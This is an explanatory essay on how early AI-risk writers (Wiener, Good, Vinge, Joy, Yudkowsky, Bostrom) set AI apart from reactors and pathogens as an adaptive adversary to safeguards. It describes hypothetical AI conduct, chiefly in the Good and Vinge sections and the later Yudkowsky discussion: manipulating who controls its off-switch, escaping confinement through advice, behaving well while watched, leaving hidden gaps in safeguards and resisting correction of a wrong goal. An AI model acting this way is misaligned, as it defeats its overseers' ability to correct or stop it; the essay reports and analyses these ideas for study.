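# Adaptive adversary or passive hazard: how early arguments about AI risk set AI apart from reactors and pathogens

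## Accidents, opponents and safeguards: the terms of the argument

A nuclear reactor's containment building is a thick shell that holds in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Engineers can work out roughly how often it will leak from the strength of its materials and the accidents likely to strain it. A warden can predict escapes much less accurately from the strength of a prison wall, because prisoners, unlike a reactor core, look for ways past it. They learn when the guards change shift and which camera has stopped working, and they time their escape accordingly.

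Between about 2002 and 2008 a few writers, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pursuing a goal would resemble a prisoner more than a reactor core. They argued that such a system could look for ways around its makers' safeguards, so safety would depend less on how often equipment breaks and more on whether its makers can outthink it. The same writers often warned against anthropomorphism, the assumption without evidence that a non-human system has human motives or feelings. They did not expect an AI to resent its keepers, but thought it could plan ways around their safeguards without resentment.

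A *safeguard* is anything people use to prevent or limit harm, such as a barrier, an off-switch, a human supervisor or isolation from networks. A *passive hazard* is a danger whose behaviour does not depend on the defences against it. An asteroid, for example, keeps to the same orbit whether or not anyone has a rocket ready to deflect it. An *adaptive adversary* is an agent that observes or predicts a defence and chooses its actions accordingly. It need not be malicious, although the word "adversary" suggests malice. Navigation software computes a route around a closed bridge without any hostility towards the people who closed it.

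An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Suppose an operator gives a machine a calculation that takes a month. If the machine can plan, it has a reason to stay switched on for the month, because switching it off would stop the calculation. It has this reason even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

### How engineers estimate the chance of an accident

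The classic attempt to quantify a passive hazard is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its document number. Before it, American reactor designers had mostly listed mishaps that seemed credible, such as a loss of outside power or a major pipe break, and designed the plant to cope with each. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*, a short history of the study, that a meteor strike was possible but did not make the list. The list did not show how likely a serious accident was.

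In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to supply the missing figure, an *accident probability*, which is the chance that a system fails in a given period. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the plan was to calculate the chances of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. About 60 people worked on the study for three years and examined two plants in detail.

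Their first tool was the event tree. An analyst starts with a mishap, say a broken cooling pipe, and goes through the safety systems that ought to respond. At each system the tree splits into one branch for success and one for failure. Every complete path through the tree is a possible accident, and its probability is the frequency of the mishap multiplied by the chance of each outcome along the path. Each chance depends on what has already happened. If the first system's failure would disable the second, the tree does not split at the second system on that path, because its failure is already certain.

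Analysts use fault trees to estimate how likely a safety system is to fail. Whole systems fail too rarely to leave a useful record, but pumps and valves fail often enough. So the analyst starts from the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it, down to individual relays and gaskets. Human error turned out to matter a good deal. In some circumstances an operator would fail to open a manual valve about once in 100 attempts, whereas a fault in the valve would keep it shut about once in 10,000.

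One of the team's illustrations follows a small pipe break through to the worst consequences. The break happens about once in 1,000 years of operating a reactor. The safety system fails about once in 100 demands, and the containment then fails in the relevant way about one time in 10. Bad weather coincides with a large population downwind about one time in 1,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly one chance in a billion per reactor per year. The total for every path that melts the core, whether or not it harmed the public, was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

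Experience alone could not have produced that figure. US commercial plants of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, but that record only makes it unlikely (at the usual 95% confidence) that the true rate is above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The rest of the estimate came from the trees. Nuclear engineers still use the older lists too, running fixed-case analysis alongside the probabilistic kind, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

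### Three barriers and a shared cause

Layered barriers look so strong because their failure probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in a million.

If a single event with a chance of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, can knock out all three barriers at once, it accounts for nearly all the risk. The independent failures add only about 1 in a million, for a total of about 101 in a million. A fourth barrier of the same quality hardly helps if the same event defeats it too. It cuts the independent part to 1 in 100 million but leaves the total at just over 100 in a million.

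Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. Bartel's example is two pumps that both break down because of bad maintenance. Overlooking such causes can make an estimate badly wrong. In the 1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident somewhere between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16 per year. At the low end, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Commission's staff did not believe the estimate and blamed the difficulty of estimating common causes.

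Rasmussen's team took much more care, but critics still found faults in its work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the event-tree and fault-tree method sound but its treatment of common causes inadequate. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they concluded that the team had understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as more important than most engineers had supposed. The method seems to have been better at finding weak points than at estimating absolute probabilities.

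More data and better models can repair errors of that sort, but sabotage posed a different problem. Rasmussen's team trusted their trees enough to dismiss any "what if" question that fell outside them, but a footnote exempted sabotage from this rule. Elsewhere they wrote that "no convincing way could be found" to estimate its probability. Lewis and colleagues, who criticised much of the study, called this omission deliberate and proper. The team did set an upper limit on the harm, arguing that a saboteur could not cause anything worse than the worst accident they had already analysed. That argument works because a reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material. Later writers disputed, among other things, whether anyone can set a similar limit for a capable AI.

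The three barriers show why a saboteur breaks the calculation. The figure of 1 in 100 is an average over whatever stresses happen to come along. Suppose each barrier gives way under one kind of stress in a hundred. Chance will rarely produce the right kind, but a planner who knows which kind it is can produce it every time. The shared cause is worse still. If one careless maintenance crew looks after all three barriers, a planner will look for that crew first, and may bribe it. The 101 in a million remains a fair estimate of accidents. It has almost no bearing on a deliberate attempt, where the uncertainty lies in what the planner knows, how good the planner is and how much time there is. This is a *contest of intelligence*, a situation whose outcome depends on which side foresees and outplans the other. (Analysts of terrorism and computer security were working on how to calculate risk against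 such opponents in the same years as the AI writers.)

Barriers are still useful against a planner, just as prisons hold most prisoners. Each extra wall is one more thing the planner has to get right, and some planners will give up or get caught. But a barrier's past record can't be used to infer the probability that it will hold against a planner.

Not every difficulty in AI risk assessment comes from opposition. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that classical methods assume analysts can specify failure modes in advance. They say this fits AI systems poorly because the systems work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque and their failures can mask errors in their outputs. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, similarly name adaptability to new contexts and inscrutability as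 obstacles. A system could have all of these properties without working against anybody. Jackson and colleagues discuss the adversarial problem separately, observing that standard frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers and do not account for an AI system as an autonomous attacker.

### From no search to foresight

So far the contrast has had two sides, but there is a good deal of territory between a reactor core and a prisoner.

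A reactor does not search for ways around its safeguards. Molten fuel may eat through a concrete floor, but heat and gravity determine where it goes, and if engineers double the floor's thickness, the fuel does not change course to avoid it.

A population of bacteria does search, but blindly. Mutations arise at random, regardless of which drug will be used. The drug kills the susceptible cells, the few resistant ones multiply, and eventually the drug stops working. Unlike a reactor core, the population has changed in response to the defence, though no bacterium planned it. Yudkowsky later counted natural selection as an optimization process for this sort of reason.

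Doctors can exploit the limits of blind search, and the arithmetic is the same as for the barriers. Suppose one cell in 100 million resists drug A and, independently, one in 100 million resists drug B. Then only one in 10^16 resists both. An infection is unlikely to contain that many cells, so giving the drugs together may well clear it. Giving them one after the other is riskier, because the survivors of drug A can multiply and later develop resistance to drug B. Resistance to different drugs can also have a common cause, since some bacteria have molecular pumps that expel several of them. But selection generally works through steps that help immediately, and it cannot favour resistance to a drug that no cell has yet encountered, except by accident.

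An adversary that can plan may get around safeguards in ways that a reactor or pathogen cannot. A prisoner, for example, can work out that a door has an alarm without setting it off, spend months on steps that achieve nothing until the last one is in place, and behave well while the guards are watching. A clean record is therefore harder to interpret when the hazard can plan. Two hundred reactor-years without an accident are decent evidence about reactors, because a reactor cannot deliberately hold back, but the same number of quiet nights in a cell block might mean that the locks are good, that nobody wants to leave, or that somebody is waiting for a chance to escape.

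A modest version of the argument about AI requires only some kind of search. A process that tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well may keep one that gets around a safeguard, even though nothing in the process foresaw the safeguard. That would be enough to distinguish AI from passive hazards such as asteroids. People could still use the methods that work against bacteria: watching for early failures, changing the defence and combining several defences.

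The stronger conclusion is that a safeguard with a perfect record might fail the first time it really matters. This assumes that the system has foresight, meaning some model of the safeguard and of the consequences of its possible actions. The system does not need consciousness, emotions or any dislike of people. Its foresight can be limited, because it only has to find one thing the designers missed.

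### Three questions

Arguments on this subject often go wrong by running together three questions, and a "yes" to one of them does not settle the others.

A system has goals, in the sense used here, if it selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome. A chess program has goals by this standard, unlike a reactor core. The standard doesn't require real desires, which programs may well lack, because a program can select winning moves without wanting anything in the human sense.

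A system can pursue a goal without that goal conflicting with the safeguard. A chess program selects winning moves and plays better than any human, yet its operator can switch it off mid-game without resistance, because the switch is not part of the game the program represents. A conflict can arise only if the safeguard obstructs the system's goal and the system somehow represents that fact. Instrumental goals are one way this could happen, since even a harmless task can give a planner a reason to avoid interruption.

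Whether a system can defeat a safeguard depends on its capability as well as its goals. A tiger in a zoo has goals that conflict with the fence, but it can't get out. Capability is always relative to the particular safeguard and the kind of skill needed to defeat it.

A bad outcome of the kind these writers feared requires a "yes" to all three questions. Someone skips the second question by arguing that a very intelligent AI would escape because it could. An experiment in which a weak system tries to avoid shutdown and fails is relevant to the first two questions but does not settle the third. The three questions also lead to different remedies. Designers might avoid building systems with far-reaching goals, try to give them goals that leave the safeguard alone, or try to build a safeguard that the system cannot beat.

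One could treat the three questions as branches of an event tree, each conditional on the one before. Giving each branch an even chance would make the combined probability one in eight. But no failure records like those for pumps and valves support such estimates, and the answers can change together as a system improves. For example, a program with no representation of its own power supply has no reason to protect it, but a more capable successor with the same goal might.

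## 1960 to 2001: machines as rivals, and a warning against treating AI as an enemy

In May 1960, *Science* printed a lecture by Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician best known for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, using a checkers-playing program as a counterexample. People who held this belief tended to assume that a machine's makers could always step in and change its course.

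### A program that beat its programmer

The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored each possible move by counting things like pieces won and lost and how freely the pieces could move, then multiplying each count by a fixed weight. They chose the move with the highest total, and seemed rigid to human opponents. A learning program occasionally stopped to review the record of earlier games, worked out which weights went best with winning, and played on with those, so tricks that used to beat it might no longer work. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had written them, though still clumsy in the endgame.

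In the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a player plans for the best reply that any opponent could make. Wiener thought a player does better by studying the particular opponent's habits and limitations, as good commanders did. Admiral Nelson, for example, judged from past battles that the continental fleets were inexperienced, and he took risks that would have been foolish against an enemy as good as his own side. Wiener thought that if Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long, indecisive war and might have lost it. Wiener applied this reasoning to admirals, chess players and game-playing programs, but he did not go on to describe a machine that studies its operators.

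Wiener's main worry outside the game was that people would find out too late what a machine was doing. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his body does not tell him its position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off-switch but not know when to press it. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a learning machine trains on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and get the country destroyed.

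The machine in these examples is a tool that carries out the wrong instructions quickly and well, and nobody is trying to get round a safeguard. Wiener's remedy was to make sure, before starting the machine, that its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In one passage, though, Wiener treated the machine as a rival. Slave-owners, he wrote, want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome had ended up running their masters' affairs. He thought that as machines improved, they would bring the takeover foreseen by the novelist Samuel Butler closer. (Butler called for war to the death against machines in 1863, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser, writing as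 lukeprog (2012).) But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such wishes.

### Good's docile machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it might leave people far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

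Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine for advice on how to control it. Its owners would have less need of that advice if the machine were docile, and no reason to trust it otherwise. Perhaps the best case for the condition is that a docile machine could help with successors that might be less docile. Good treats the machine as an adviser rather than a faulty tool or an opponent, and he hoped it would be obedient without explaining why it would be. Even so, the paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

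Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had been even more cheerful. Machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could give useful political and economic advice. He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives, because they feel no pleasure or pain, by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had one. He considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better machine to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. If America and Russia each built an ultraintelligent machine, he expected the two to confer, possibly by satellite, and join up into one. He thought this could lead to world government, preferably with the United Nations in control. His guess for the date was 1978.

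By 1970, Good was treating the machine as something that might work against its owners. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots, so that no human remained at the switch. It could then have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, just as they should watch that of politicians.

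This machine is an adaptive adversary in the full sense. The safeguard is a switch with a person beside it, and the machine leaves the switch alone and works on the choice of person. Each step looks harmless or even generous when it happens, and the operators' record of never having needed the switch stays clean throughout. Good described all this 23 years before the better-known argument about confinement, though he took it for granted that the machine would mind being switched off. (Fiction was moving the same way. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.)

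### Vinge's prisoner

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years (Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, agreed that such minds were coming and that they threatened the human position. But he thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge replied that such confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

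Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

At a million to one, no guard could keep up by being diligent, because a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds outside. A master who spends two minutes reading a message gives the prisoner nearly four years to plan the next one, and a master who sleeps for eight hours before replying gives him about 900 years.

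However, speed gives the prisoner more time to think, not more information. If the masters send one message a day, he waits more than 2,700 of his own years for each. He can test an idea on them only as fast as they react, and if they accept only yes or no answers to questions they have already chosen, he has little to work with. But people build such a machine because they want its help, and to use that help they have to act on what it tells them. The prisoner in Vinge's story escapes through the advice he gives. The masters can make the link safer by narrowing it, but they then get less help from him.

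Vinge doubted that speed mattered most. He called a speeded-up human mind only "weakly superhuman", guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and asked whether a dog with a speeded-up mind would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. But his prisoner doesn't need much insight, because he is a human looking for a way around an arrangement that other humans devised.

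The prisoner in Vinge's story also wants to get out, because anyone who imagines being locked in a house imagines wanting to leave. The story bears on whether a fast mind *could* defeat its confinement, but not on whether it would have a goal that the confinement obstructs, since the audience supplies that goal without noticing. The story plainly depicts an opponent, and Vinge rejected the alternative outright. He wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

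Drexler's other method was to build rules into the mind, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws forbidding robots to harm people. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted versions, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The safeguard would then fail without the machine outwitting anyone, because people would choose to do without it.

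### Joy and machines that copy themselves

The best-known alarm about AI before Yudkowsky's, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), had a different basis. The essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, grouped intelligent robots with genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three can replicate. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that a bomb goes off once, but one robot can become many.

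Replication is dangerous because the number of copies can grow so fast that a small accident gets out of hand before anyone responds. Something that copies itself every hour becomes about 1,000 copies after ten hours and about a billion after 30. Joy gave the example of "gray goo", tiny machines that spread like pollen and consume the living world after a laboratory mishap. Such machines can be dangerous without reacting to the people trying to stop them. Their population shrinks if defenders destroy more than half the copies every hour, which takes speed but not cleverness. A machine can also be dangerous without replicating, as Good's machine, with its hand-picked operators, is dangerous as a single copy.

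Imperfect copying does allow a blind kind of search. Joy mentioned bacteria resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes resistant to the insecticide DDT, but as examples of unintended consequences in complex systems. The opponents in his essay are mostly people. Building a nuclear weapon had taken rare materials and protected information, whereas he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or a single fanatic. If a terrorist used an engineered plague, the adaptive adversary would be the terrorist rather than the plague.

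Joy came closer to treating machines as rivals when he quoted other writers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space in a free market, much as North American mammals displaced South American marsupials once a land bridge joined the continents. Such robots would be rivals, but one species can displace another without planning against it. Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber, in which people become unable to switch machines off even though no machine opposes them. People hand over more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society cannot run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski wrote that he was not suggesting the machines would seize power.

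Joy's reasons for distrusting defences show the difference. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield to protect the living world from dangerous replicators. Joy thought it might malfunction and attack what it was meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He considered shields against robots and engineered organisms unworkable in the time available and at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He did not argue that a robot would study the shield and find a gap in it. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue some kinds of knowledge, modelled on the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. His worries about that plan concerned verification, or how to catch people who cheat.

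### Yudkowsky against the adversarial attitude

Good in 1970 and Vinge in 1993 had pictured an AI as a clever prisoner or courtier. In June 2001, Yudkowsky explained at near-book length why he thought this was a bad way to approach the problem. He did so before any of the best-known statements of the adversary argument and five years before his own 2006 draft on why safeguards fail, so his objection was not a later softening of that argument. He returned to the objection much later as a rule for designing AI.

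Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, agreed with Vinge about confinement, writing that a cautious designer should assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He also ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such methods might work very well in the short term but would fail completely in the long term. Vinge had concluded from much the same premise that people could not count on controlling superhuman minds, whereas Yudkowsky proposed building a mind that did not need forcible control, which he called Friendly AI.

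Yudkowsky thought people found the idea hard to take seriously because they kept imagining AIs as people. One of his headings reads "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". Some writers pictured enslaved humans and worried about revolt, while others pictured allies who might betray us or friends whose friendship might not last. He thought they were all using instincts that evolved for dealing with other humans. A person forced to work for someone else already has plans and interests, and tends to resent having them overridden. But Yudkowsky held that selfishness was a product of natural selection, and that a designed mind need not have it.

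He did not conclude that AI was safe, but he complained that Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that published *Creating Friendly AI*, made the same distinction in a later statement, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It said that robots that resent their low status belong in science fiction, and that the more plausible danger is that AIs might use scarce resources humans need to survive.

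#### Diabolic and golemic wishes

The book's section "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude" starts with stories about wishes, some of which Wiener had used earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener took such tales to be about magic that grants wishes literally. Yudkowsky noticed that wishes in stories go wrong in two different ways.

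He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. A compact cluster of readings near the centre satisfies both the letter and the spirit of the wish, while readings around the edges satisfy only the letter. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory asks for as many bottles as possible, the central readings all involve bottles that somebody will buy, and a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles is at the edge.

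In the *diabolic* version, whoever grants the wish understands it well enough but has tendencies of its own that push it toward an extreme reading. When a man asks for renewed youth, a djinn who resents taking orders turns him into a baby. In the *golemic* version, named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, the servant has no such tendencies but doesn't grasp what the person meant, so it picks a more or less random reading. Yudkowsky borrowed examples from the novelist Terry Pratchett, whose golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

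How much careful wording helps depends on whether the servant is a golem, whose failures can be treated as accidents, or a devil, an opponent that chooses to do harm. Suppose 1,000 readings fit the wording of a wish and 100 of them are harmful. A golem that picks a reading at random does harm one time in ten. If the wisher adds clauses that rule out 90 of the harmful readings, 910 remain, ten of them harmful. The golem then does harm about one time in 91, which makes the wish roughly nine times safer. A devil does harm every time, with or without the extra clauses, because it needs only one harmful reading.

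Yudkowsky thought that most of the nontechnical debate about making AI friendly consisted of trying to word wishes so that a fairy-tale devil could not twist them. He pointed out that people routinely interpret their own wishes sensibly. Someone who decides to cross the street does not pave it over by mistake or spend the rest of his life crossing it, although "cross the street" can be twisted to mean either. Yudkowsky inferred that minds do not inevitably misread wishes, and that the problem arises when one mind tries to impose a wish on another.

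Yudkowsky argued that builders should give an AI whatever in themselves produces their wishes, so that it forms the same wishes by itself instead of receiving them as orders. He called this "unity of will", meaning unity with an idealised, altruistic human rather than with the particular programmers who built the AI. He admitted that parts of this sounded "a little mystical", particularly his prediction that the best programmers in the field would at some point seriously try to become Friendly themselves.

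He saw little use in safeguards against an AI that had already turned against people. He wrote that people pile up barriers against situations that would arise only long after the AI had started to go wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In the prison comparison, an inmate far more capable than the warders will eventually get out, so the important work is whatever determines whether he wants to escape.

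### Safeguards that the AI would want

Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards. He distinguished an *adversarial paranoid*, who fears betrayal, from a *professional paranoid*, who fears mistakes. Both might install, for example, a program that checks the AI's goals every night for unexpected changes. The adversarial paranoid would do so to catch the AI scheming, and the professional paranoid because radiation sometimes flips a bit in computer memory and programmers make errors, either of which could turn a Friendly AI into something else.

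Under the goal system Yudkowsky proposed, the AI should agree with the professional paranoid. Friendliness would be its only ultimate goal, or "supergoal". Everything else would be a subgoal, desirable only so far as the AI predicted that it would lead to Friendliness. The AI would predict that a flipped bit might produce an intelligence that it would itself regard as unfriendly, with bad results for people, and that a nightly check would make this less likely. It would therefore want the check.

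Yudkowsky's practical reason for insisting on the AI's agreement was that he expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own program. If programmers add a check that nothing in the AI's goals supports, a later rewrite may drop it. He wanted features that the AI would put back if somebody deleted them. He joked that a programmer who started to think about "controlling" the AI should lose his licence.

If unity of will worked, it would also turn a contest of intelligence back into a problem of reliability. Flipped bits are a passive hazard, since no intelligence times them or aims them at the weakest check. The builders could therefore multiply the failure rates of independent checks together, as reactor engineers do. The AI could even use its intelligence to look for failures that the programmers had overlooked.

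### If the builders get the will wrong

All of this assumes that builders can give an AI the will they intend. The example of crossing the street shows only that a mind interprets its own wishes sensibly, and an AI with unintended goals would interpret those sensibly too. Yudkowsky's plan removes the gap between an order and the way the AI interprets it, but the builders still have to make the AI want what they want, and they could just as easily make a mistake there.

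Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and the AI wipes out humanity by converting the whole Solar System into computing machinery. He answered that the story alarms people because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that this would be unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not need to compromise. This is a good answer to the golem, which fails because it doesn't understand, but it doesn't address the devil, who understands the customer perfectly and is pursuing something else. The AI in the sceptic's story resents nobody and uses the Solar System because it is useful for its goal. Yudkowsky accepted that some of the better speculations concerned an AI with an unforeseen tendency of this inhuman kind, but he set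 aside most stories of misread wishes as anthropomorphic.

The safeguards would not reliably catch such a mistake. The AI supports them because they protect its supergoal, so if the programmers have got the supergoal slightly wrong, the same reasoning leads it to protect the wrong one. The nightly check would then help prevent the error from being corrected by accident. All the checks also rely on the AI's will to maintain them, so a single fault in that will could undermine them all, just as a mistake by the single maintenance crew could disable all three barriers.

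Yudkowsky foresaw part of this. He wanted the AI to treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as fallible, to consider what they had intended, and to be able to choose between moralities, so that it could reach the right one "regardless of any mistakes the programmers made". Such an AI might well accept correction that a more rigid one would resist. But the programmers would have to build in this willingness to look past their mistakes, and they could get that wrong too. His proposal reduces how much they must get right, which may make the problem easier, but it doesn't remove the problem.

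The builders would also find it hard to tell from outside whether they had succeeded. A Friendly AI would help them design safeguards, but an unfriendly one with enough foresight might help too, while leaving a gap that only it knew about. To tell the two apart, the builders would need at least some checks that did not depend on the AI's good will, which means planning for an opponent after all.

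Yudkowsky's case against such checks is strongest for an AI far more intelligent than its builders, and much weaker for an earlier system that they can still outthink. He partly conceded this when he said that methods relying on limited intelligence might work well for a while. During that period, the builders could also find a mistake in the AI's will in time to correct it.

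## 2002 to 2004: where the first catalogues of existential risk placed AI

Yudkowsky's book on Friendly AI soon reached academic philosophy. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) included a badly programmed AI in his list of ways humanity might end, and referred readers to an early version of the book for further analysis. He defined an *existential risk* as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

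Few people were working on existential risk at the time. Bostrom (2009) later counted three serious books and one major paper, his own. Two of the books came out soon after the paper, one by the astronomer Martin Rees in 2003 and the other by the American judge Richard Posner in 2004. Anyone who catalogues such risks has to decide where to put AI, and the obvious choices are with accidents, like a leaking reactor, or with deliberate acts, like a terrorist's bomb.

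### Eleven ways to go extinct

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", they reach some advanced form but realise only a small part of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper" they gradually lose what they value. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". He listed eleven bangs in rough order of probability, and offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm assertion.

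Bostrom's probabilities were the best subjective estimates people can make with what they know, unlike the accident probabilities that Rasmussen's team calculated from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. The first atomic explosion was an existential risk by that standard, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

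Bostrom also argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since the first error leaves no opportunity to learn from it. This applies equally to a large asteroid and an AI, so it does not set AI apart. Smaller asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones occur, but most of the serious risks have no precedent of any size. Yudkowsky later stressed this lack of precedent in the case of AI.

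Bostrom did not ask which of the eleven dangers could plan around a defence, but his descriptions mostly settle the matter.

| Bostrom's entry, in his order | What would start it | What could plan around a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A malicious person, or an arms race | The attackers |
| 2. Nuclear holocaust | War, by decision or by accident | The states at war |
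| 3. Shutdown of a simulation we live in | A decision by whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |
| 4. Badly programmed superintelligence | A programmer's mistake | The machine |
| 5. Genetically engineered pathogen | An attacker, or a laboratory mistake | The attacker, if there is one |
| 6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | An engineering mistake | Nothing |
| 7. Something unforeseen | Unknown | Unknown |
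| 8. Physics disaster | An experiment | Nothing |
| 9. Natural disease | Natural causes | Nothing |
| 10. Asteroid or comet impact | Natural causes | Nothing |
| 11. Runaway global warming | Greenhouse gases | Nothing |

The dangers that involve a planner are all in the top five entries of Bostrom's list, and the fourth, superintelligence, is the only one in which people create the planner by mistake. Bostrom himself divided the dangers into man-made and natural ones, which groups superintelligence with particle accelerators, and he concluded that nearly all the worst were man-made.

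### A mistake followed by a plan

Bostrom's entry on AI is only a few sentences long. He writes that the makers of the first superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, might by mistake give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, a shorter version of the story Yudkowsky had discussed, a machine turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem.

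Bostrom suggested that the mistake might be to turn a subgoal into a supergoal. People want a problem solved for some further purpose, such as building a better bridge or the pleasure of knowing the answer, and they would give up on the solution long before the search for it destroyed the planet. A machine whose only ultimate goal is the solution has no reason to give up.

Up to the moment the machine starts work, this is an accident, because nobody means any harm and a more careful programmer might have avoided it. But taking the solar system apart requires a long series of well-chosen actions, and the machine chooses them as deliberately as a terrorist chooses a target. These actions do not quite fit Bostrom's definition either, because he wrote of a deliberate act *of destruction*, and the machine is trying to do mathematics and has no interest in destroying anything.

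Whether the danger is classed as an accident or an attack matters because the two call for different precautions, as Bostrom's treatment of nanotechnology shows. He thought that responsible engineers had many ways to prevent an accidental release of self-copying robots like those of Joy's "gray goo". They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would disable them. He therefore ranked the accident sixth. He ranked malicious use first because someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would leave out these precautions, and because he expected a destructive robot to be considerably easier to make than a defence against it.

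The precautions against accident work because the robots do not look for ways around them. A robot that needs a rare chemical runs out of it outside the laboratory and does not try to work out how to make more. In *End of the world?*, a review of Rees's book, the physicist Robert Park (2003) dismissed runaway nanomachines for much the same reason. He pointed out that bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, but have not covered the Earth because they run out of food and have no legs or wings to reach more. This is a decent argument about mindless replicators, but it would not apply to a machine that could plan how to reach more resources. A sealed environment may also be less secure when its contents can study the seal. Bostrom recommended sealed environments for nanotechnology but did not mention them for AI.

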